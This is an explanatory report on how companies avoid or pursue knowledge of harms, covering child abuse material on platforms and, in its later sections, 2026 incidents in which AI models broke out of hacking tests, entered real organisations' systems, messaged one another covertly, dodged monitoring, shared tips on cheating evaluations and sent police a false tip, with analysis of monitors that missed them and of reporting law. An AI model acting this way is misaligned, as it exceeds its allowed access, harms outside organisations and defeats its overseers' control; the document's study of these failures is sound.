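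In a 2020 message, Apple executive Eric Friedman called the company the "greatest platform for distributing child porn", according to a lawsuit quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026). Friedman attributed this to Apple putting privacy ahead of the safety work that other platforms did. In the same exchange, Friedman said Apple had chosen not to know in enough places that it could not say how much material there was. This is good evidence that at least one executive saw the ignorance as a choice, though Friedman attributed it to Apple's priorities rather than a fear of having to report.

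Heat Initiative suggests a financial motive. In a survey, 5 per cent of American men said they had deliberately viewed pornography of someone under 18, and the group estimates that about 1.06 million of them keep such material in cloud storage. It multiplies that figure by the share of adults who own an iPhone (58 per cent) and the share of those who pay for iCloud (64 per cent) to get 393,000 men. This assumes that offenders buy the same phones as everyone else and keep the material in the storage they pay for. With similar estimates for Britain and Australia, the group puts Apple's revenue from these customers at about $150 million over five years. Even if that is right, the sum is tiny compared with Apple's revenue of about $400 billion a year, and a poor explanation for the decision.

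West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026 under consumer protection law. *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, from the state attorney general's office, calls Apple's failure to use available detection technology "a choice". Section 2258A lets companies make that choice, so the state needed a different law. In an earlier suit by victims, Apple relied on Section 230, which protects online services from many lawsuits over what their customers post or store.

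### Amazon's training data

Companies that train AI models on pictures from the web can collect child abuse material without meaning to. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images among those listed in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Outsiders cannot run the same check on a company's private collection.

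Before training its models, Amazon compared billions of items from the public web with hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and in 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The reports were almost useless to the police because they did not include the images' sources. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information about the underlying content". Amazon says it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

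Amazon had set its software to accept loose matches, which catches altered copies of an abuse image but also flags innocent pictures. After people reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told the Senate that 99.6 per cent of its reports were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. The retracted reports made up about one in 20 of all the reports NCMEC had counted for 2025.

Amazon's search also damaged its reputation. Companies mark AI-related reports by ticking a box labelled "Generative AI". When NCMEC disclosed that it had received 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon, the press described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn pointed out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn blamed both the ambiguous form and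 Amazon's failure to explain what it was sending.

A rival that saw this could scan less or scan more carefully. Amazon itself began scanning more carefully after a Senate inquiry began in April 2026. Its staff now confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and its reports include the source addresses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon had said in January that it did not have the information needed for an actionable report, so at least some of that information was obtainable.

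According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also said they had scanned their training data. Google and OpenAI said they had reported possible CSAM, and Anthropic said it had made no such reports. Meta would not say whether it had found any.

An NCMEC official said in that article that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports" from training data. Two months later, NCMEC put the number at more than 12,000. Neither figure shows how much data each company checked or how loosely it matched images, so a developer that reported nothing may have had clean data or searched poorly.

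### Why Congress has not ordered scanning

A law requiring platforms to scan for child abuse material could make it harder to convict the people they catch. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so the police usually need a warrant to read someone's email. The amendment does not restrict a private company that searches on its own initiative, but if the government compels the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent and exclude the evidence it finds.

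The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to railways in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents, and the Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered those tests even though private companies carried them out. Requiring a plant to sample its own soil does not raise this problem, because the plant is not searching anyone else's property.

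*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) showed how easily a CSAM case can raise a Fourth Amendment problem. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. Judge Neil Gorsuch, then on a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC was a government entity or at least acted as the government's agent. Congress had given it duties and powers that no ordinary charity has, including permission to receive images that are illegal for others to possess. By opening the email and the other three attachments, the analyst went beyond what AOL's software had examined and conducted a new search without a warrant. Ackerman's conviction stood because the same court ruled in 2020 that NCMEC had relied on the law in good faith.

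Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether investigators need a warrant to open a file that a company's software matched but none of its employees viewed. *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020) did not require one. *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and *United States v. Maher* (2024) did, although the court in *Maher* still allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

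Courts have mostly agreed that a company's own scan is a private search. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that section 2258A had turned Yahoo and Facebook into government agents, because a duty to report is different from a duty to search. The subsection that lets platforms choose not to search therefore also helps prosecutors use the material that other platforms find.

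Compulsory scanning might still survive a challenge. The Supreme Court upheld the warrantless railway tests because their purpose was safety, and a scan designed to produce tips for the police would be harder to defend on that ground. But the Court has also held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, since it reveals only something illegal. A perfectly accurate hash match might be exempt for the same reason, but Amazon's software would not be, because it was wrong 99.6 per cent of the time.

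### Scanning in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids member states from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what their users store or send. EU privacy rules also restrict voluntary scanning of private messages.

Those privacy rules began to cover online messaging services in December 2020, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe. NCMEC found that reports concerning the EU fell by 58 per cent over the next 18 weeks. Child abuse is unlikely to have fallen nearly that much, so the drop is some of the clearest evidence that the number of reports depends on how hard platforms look.

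Companies that scan private messages for child abuse material risk breaking EU privacy law unless they have an exemption. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption for voluntary scanning, which it later extended to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it again, to April 2028. The Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law would have let authorities order scanning on particular services, but member states' governments removed those orders from their negotiating position in November 2025.

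### Research on children in virtual reality

Meta reports more child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than any other company, but current and former employees accuse it of deliberately not learning about children in virtual reality. The Washington Post reported on their documents, which concern Meta's Quest headsets and shared virtual spaces, and senators discussed them at a hearing in September 2025.

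According to the employees, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on young people's safety after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies in 2021. The lawyers advised researchers to avoid collecting data showing that children under 13 were using the headsets. They also suggested putting sensitive work under attorney-client privilege, much as lawyers do after data breaches.

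In the most serious allegation, two Meta researchers said their manager ordered them to delete the recording and their notes of an interview in Germany. In the interview, a teenager had told them that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. If Meta deleted the records to hide what the teenager had said, this was concealment, whereas steering a study away from young children would be strategic ignorance.

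Meta called the allegations a false narrative pieced together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of approved studies shows that Meta did not stop all such research, but not which questions the lawyers removed.

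The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In virtual reality, that information can include the child's voice. The duty applies from the start to services aimed at children, but to general-audience services only when the company has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission tells companies with general-audience services that they need not investigate their users' ages. Fines can exceed $50,000 per violation.

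If a Meta researcher records a nine-year-old using a parent's headset, the company may then know it has a child user and would have to obtain consent or remove the child. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told senators that this was why the company avoided acknowledging children whose presence was obvious to anyone using the headsets. One employee had warned colleagues of a "child problem" in 2017. In 2023 Meta began letting children aged 10 to 12 use Quest through accounts their parents control. This gave families a lawful way to let those children use the headsets, but it did not show Meta which children were still using an adult's account.

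The lawyers' advice is unusually direct evidence of motive, though they might have given much of it even without the privacy law, for fear of leaks and bad publicity. A later ruling supports part of the employees' account. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability, and held that privilege did not protect those communications. Meta replied that the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any findings. The case concerned social media, so it does not establish what happened in the virtual reality research.

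Some members of Congress have proposed replacing the actual knowledge standard with one that also covers knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances, a form of constructive knowledge. Blocking a study would then protect a company less, because children's voices in its virtual rooms could be enough to trigger the duty.

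## AI companies' searches of their own test logs in 2026

AI developers often already hold the evidence of an incident, whereas a company can avoid creating evidence of children in virtual reality by not recording interviews. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keep transcripts of their evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves). The transcripts include the model's actions and much of its written reasoning, so staff can read them months later and find something that everyone missed. But the companies have far more transcripts than people could read, and before July 2026 neither routinely checked every transcript from its hacking tests.

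### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company itself detected the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model had carried it out.

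On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities, for which it had relaxed their safeguards. The models were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the activity, and they connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

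OpenAI went public about a day after learning that its models were responsible, but it had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents (models that work through tasks on their own) exchanging messages through a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same kind of messages. They decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents overloaded the shared system in early July, the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using it to communicate.

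OpenAI admits that it should have acted sooner on some of these signs. The signs are weak evidence of strategic ignorance, because staff did investigate the June alert. The people making decisions apparently did not learn what one team knew, which suggests carelessness instead. Staff may also have been reluctant to interrupt an important test, but that is speculation.

OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not use it on the evaluations that led to the breach. The company later concluded that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

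OpenAI then searched more widely. By 28 July it had found a few cases, some during other evaluations, in which models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026). The news site CTech reported that one of Reuters' sources described the newly discovered incidents as limited in scope. OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

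### Anthropic's first search

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have had internet access, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had entered the computer systems of three organisations, in one case gaining access to several hundred rows of data in a live database. Anthropic tried to contact all three on 27 July but could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

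All three incidents occurred in tests that an outside firm, Irregular, helped run. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If it had checked a random 10 per cent of the runs, it would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. The chance of finding all three incidents, one of which comprised four runs concerning the same organisation, would have been about 0.3 per cent. With a 1 per cent sample, the chance of finding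 even one incident would have been about 6 per cent.

Outsiders noticed part of one incident when a public software library's security systems automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but nobody appears to have traced it to Anthropic before the company came forward. Hugging Face had also caught an intruder without knowing whose it was. For AI developers, the chance of outside detection in the leaking tank inequality therefore has to be the chance that someone both notices the damage and identifies the model.

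### A missed incident and a wider search

Anthropic relied on AI agents for its first search to cope with the number of transcripts and publish quickly, but the agents missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

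Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The company described the search's two stages on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the second stage. People could not have done this review by hand. At one minute per transcript, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read 9.2 million, and some of the hacking tests lasted more than a day.

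The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but the scan could have missed incidents at either stage. A transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, even if the model had damaged Anthropic's own network. Transcripts that outside testers had kept or deleted might not have been available to search.

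In the second stage, Claude judged what another model had been doing, and it could have accepted a mistaken explanation. Anthropic found this weakness in a separate monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's reasoning. That monitor would have missed one of the July incidents because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The second-stage scan caught that incident, but a model checking transcripts from closely related models may share some of their blind spots.

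The scan found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small check. A scan that caught each incident only half the time would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the scan, so they were an easier test than incidents it had never seen.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. This access matters because a company's first account of its own failure may be too generous. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting models to act as people intend). Anthropic itself withdrew that description in September, before METR had finished its work. It said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated belief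 that the systems were simulated, because Claude had discounted considerable evidence that they were real.

### One testing firm and four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it two days later that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and that one had broken into a real website. Google and Meta had similar incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

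The order of events suggests that Anthropic's search helped uncover the incidents at the other companies. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection before the July review. Irregular might have discovered it soon anyway, but the tests had been running for months without anyone noticing it.

Another tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found incidents by monitoring its own tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access in a hacking test that began on 25 July. Three days later its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It documented 19 unauthorised actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute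 found them in days, whereas the incidents in Irregular's tests took months to come to light.

The table shows how each developer learned of the main incidents.

| Developer and incident | How the developer learned | When it knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Its own security alert | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Search of 141,006 test runs | 24 July | 30 July |
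| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | 29 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI, UK institute's test | The institute told it | 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | Late July | By August |
| Google, Irregular's tests | Irregular told it | Late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic, January incident | Assembling transcripts for METR | August | 9 September |

Google took about seven weeks to confirm publicly that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Strategic ignorance cannot explain the delay, because Google already knew. Whether the delay was concealment depends partly on when the three companies found out, and Google or Irregular may have told them privately long before September.

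### Tens of thousands of events

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were also investigating tens of thousands of mostly less serious cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). The Axios report, published on 26 September, was based on unnamed sources. The cases included attempts to leave test environments or avoid monitoring. Some attempts had failed, some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm.

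A total like this depends heavily on how many tests a company runs and what it counts. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, but Anthropic had designed the task so that leaving was the only way to solve it. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A developer that tests more and keeps better records may appear to have a worse problem, as with platforms' reports of child abuse material.

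Some of the newly disclosed events affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

OpenAI was less open about when it learned of another incident, in which its agents took over a wiki site and used it to exchange tips on cheating in evaluations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI gave no date in its public statement and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Fortune also reported an allegation that OpenAI executives had pressured employees to keep quiet about the incident. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. Knowing about the takeover and keeping it from the site's owners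 would resemble concealment, but the public evidence does not establish that OpenAI did this.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a further report on incidents it considered much less severe than the earlier four. The examples include models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and obtaining restricted data. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that one model sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world effects. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

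As the October report illustrates, Anthropic's September scan had ruled out only further incidents as severe as the first four. Less severe events may have gone unreported because nobody had decided they were worth reporting.

### Which developers searched

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described broad searches of their own records. Anthropic has given more detail about its methods, including how many transcripts it searched and what its first search missed. OpenAI has published a fuller timeline of one incident and admitted there were earlier warnings.

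Google and Meta have acknowledged incidents that Irregular found in its tests, but neither appears to have published a review of its own records comparable to Anthropic's. The same seems true of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, and of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. As with child abuse material in training data, a developer's silence may mean that it had no incidents or that it searched poorly. Developers that did not use Irregular would not have had the same faulty set-up, though they could have had others.

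Anthropic publicly urged other developers to do similar reviews. A developer that has read this advice and knows what Anthropic found has less excuse for ignorance than it had in June if it still does not look. But it could reasonably check its riskiest tests first, and it may not have kept good enough records for a full search.

### Why the companies looked and disclosed

The number of known incidents rose in the summer of 2026 largely because companies looked for them. Some would probably have stayed unknown otherwise, especially the January incident and those that two of the affected organisations had not noticed. This does not show that anyone had deliberately avoided looking before. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk, which is a plausible reason for not checking it closely. Both companies were monitoring other parts of their work, and neither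 is known to have cut back its checks for fear of having to report what it found.

The companies' conduct is also evidence against the simplest version of the incentive, in which anyone who expects a finding to bring bad publicity prefers not to look. Anthropic searched even though it had just seen the attention that OpenAI received. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, it was doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The leaking tank inequality can explain why a company with no duty to report would search, but not why these companies told the public.

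The companies probably disclosed incidents partly because they feared that someone else would do so first. Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach and called in law enforcement when OpenAI linked its models to it on 20 July. Investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI even if it had stayed silent. Anthropic published its first three incidents three days after contacting the affected organisations and Irregular, so people outside the company already knew enough to reveal them. Employees could also have leaked incidents, and by September people familiar with the reviews were telling reporters about events.

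This explanation works better for the decision to publish than for the decision to search. When Anthropic began its review, nobody outside the company is known to have suspected the incidents it found. But OpenAI's breach had made it seem more likely that Anthropic's tests had a similar fault. Finding an open connection also meant the company could close it before another model did more damage. In the terms of the inequality, early discovery therefore saved more than it would have for a company with an old leak and no further tests planned.

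Openness could also improve a company's reputation. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that other AI executives were publicly demanding more details of the breach three days after OpenAI's announcement. A company that volunteered its own incidents could look better than one that others had caught. Anthropic drew such a contrast in its July account, pointing out that it had found its incidents through a "proactive review" and that its models had not needed a new vulnerability to reach the internet. It also cited the incidents in arguing for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development, so disclosure served its policy aims. The companies may also have sincerely wanted to warn others, and their statements do not show how much each motive mattered.

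The October disclosures are weaker evidence of voluntary openness because, according to Stan, the White House required disclosure by then. The earlier disclosures came during a few months of intense public interest. Headlines such as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) gave a company that had searched its own records much the same publicity as one whose victim had raised the alarm. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that share information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A developer that had not yet searched could see how much the searches had found and how much attention they had brought.

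## What AI incident laws require developers to find out

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their test records in the summer of 2026 without a clear legal duty to do so. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that set deadlines for reporting incidents but mostly let developers decide how hard to look for them. In addition to requiring incident reports, EU law requires developers of the most capable models to test them.

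### When the clock starts in three states

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), calls its approach "very light-touch".

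California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not define "discovering" and, unlike the US rules on health data, does not mention incidents that a diligent organization would have discovered.

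New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They copy most of California's definitions but shorten its 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, uses the same test but also starts the 72 hours when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred.

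Suppose that at noon on Monday an engineer reads a test transcript in which a model seems to have secretly switched off the software that monitors it. In California, the company could investigate for weeks before concluding that it had discovered an incident, and then take another 15 days to report it. In New York or Illinois, the transcript alone might support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which would make the report due by noon on Thursday. If nobody reads the transcript, the reporting period probably doesn't start in any of the three states.

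The states have made reporting fairly easy. A developer only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from public records requests. Members of the public can also report incidents, which slightly raises the chance of outside detection. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

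### Whether the Hugging Face breach counted

A late report is a violation only if the event was a critical safety incident, and few events are. The three states recognise the same four types of critical safety incident. Three of the four types require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. While SB 53 was before the legislature, lawmakers narrowed some of these types to incidents that cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

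The fourth type requires no harm. It occurs only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

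Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions to OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, which could count as deception, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. The condition that the evaluation not be designed to elicit deception was arguably met, because it was designed to measure hacking ability. An increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to establish, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

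California officials said the breach fell below the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous. The report is supposed to produce that information, but the law requires a report only once the developer has it. This creates another opportunity for strategic ignorance, because a developer could know exactly what its model did and still avoid studying what the behaviour implies about catastrophic risk. The SEC's rule on data breaches has a similar weakness, but it at least forbids companies to delay unreasonably in deciding whether a breach is material.

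A company that voluntarily discloses an incident may still face legal action over it. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and sued it in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Silence might not have protected OpenAI, but another developer could still conclude from the case that finding an incident creates legal risk even when the law doesn't require a report.

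*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach. This is some evidence that developers do not generally want to avoid reporting, but stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI's own incident was already public.

### Summaries of assessments that nobody has to make

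SB 53 also covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. New York and Illinois have nearly identical clauses.

Arnold and Llerena warn against this kind of rule. They argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

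Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of its code. Two months of careful testing might show that the model sometimes hides what it is doing, and the developer would have to include this in its summary. If the developer tested for only two days, it would probably find nothing and write a reassuring summary. Both tests are equally acceptable under the clause on summaries.

Other parts of SB 53 make skipping an assessment riskier. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents and how it assesses catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer must follow its framework, so one that promised two months of testing and did two days would break the law. It also must not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good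 faith.

But developers write their own frameworks. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A developer that did not want to know about a danger could promise vague or easy tests. It could also weaken an earlier promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Arnold and Llerena's argument is therefore weaker for tests a developer has already promised than for those it has not. The maximum fine of $1 million is also at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

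Whistleblowers could expose some skipped tests. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law's disclosure rules or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Such an employee would be protected for reporting that the company had skipped a test its framework required. If the framework did not require the test, the employee would need evidence of the danger, which the test might have provided. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, so staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular would probably not qualify.

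New York's Act contains no whistleblower protection of its own. Illinois protects largely the same employees as California does, and requires large developers to share anonymous internal complaints with their officers and directors every quarter.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), gives the case for letting developers design their own assessments. Developers hold much of the expertise, and AI changes so quickly that premature rules could lock in ineffective policies. SB 53 is meant to combine this freedom with government checks on what companies claim. A minimum test written into law could become obsolete within months, but checking a company's claims can't show what a test would have found if the company never ran it.

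Illinois has the strongest check of the three states. It became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year, give it access to the materials it reasonably needs, and pay it regardless of its conclusions. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its own framework, so it should notice if promised tests weren't run, but a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass.

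California considered requiring audits starting in 2030 but dropped the requirement. New York also dropped a requirement for third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have made developers record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final Act omits this requirement too, but it lets state officials write rules that require more information from developers.

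### Testing as a legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act depends less on what a developer happens to discover. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

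These are separate duties, so a company that skips an evaluation breaks the law even if no incident is ever discovered. The fine can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This largely answers Arnold and Llerena's objection, provided that regulators can tell a good evaluation from a poor one.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail than the EU AI Act. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to give its evaluators adequate time and access, to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and to send the results to the EU's AI Office when it releases a model. Meta refused to sign the Code but is still subject to the Act.

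The code also sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods begin when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have run until 25 July, but it would not have started if OpenAI had never checked.

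To make such ignorance less likely, the code recommends that companies consider outside sources, such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. A developer that followed this advice in July would have read about Hugging Face's unidentified intruder and might have checked its own tests. The code does not specify how many test transcripts a company must review.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time to report | Must the developer look? |
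|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | As its own framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | As its own framework promises |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | As its own framework promises, with yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | Awareness that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days | Must evaluate its most capable models |

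OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act made the breach reportable but may not cover future incidents.

The Act's wording allows such gaps. According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to listed harms such as death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but many of the terms are vague or undefined. A model's escape from its test environment might not qualify if it harmed nobody. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and a company whose incident involved only unreleased models would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

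Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a second case, in which the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, after a public library of software. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

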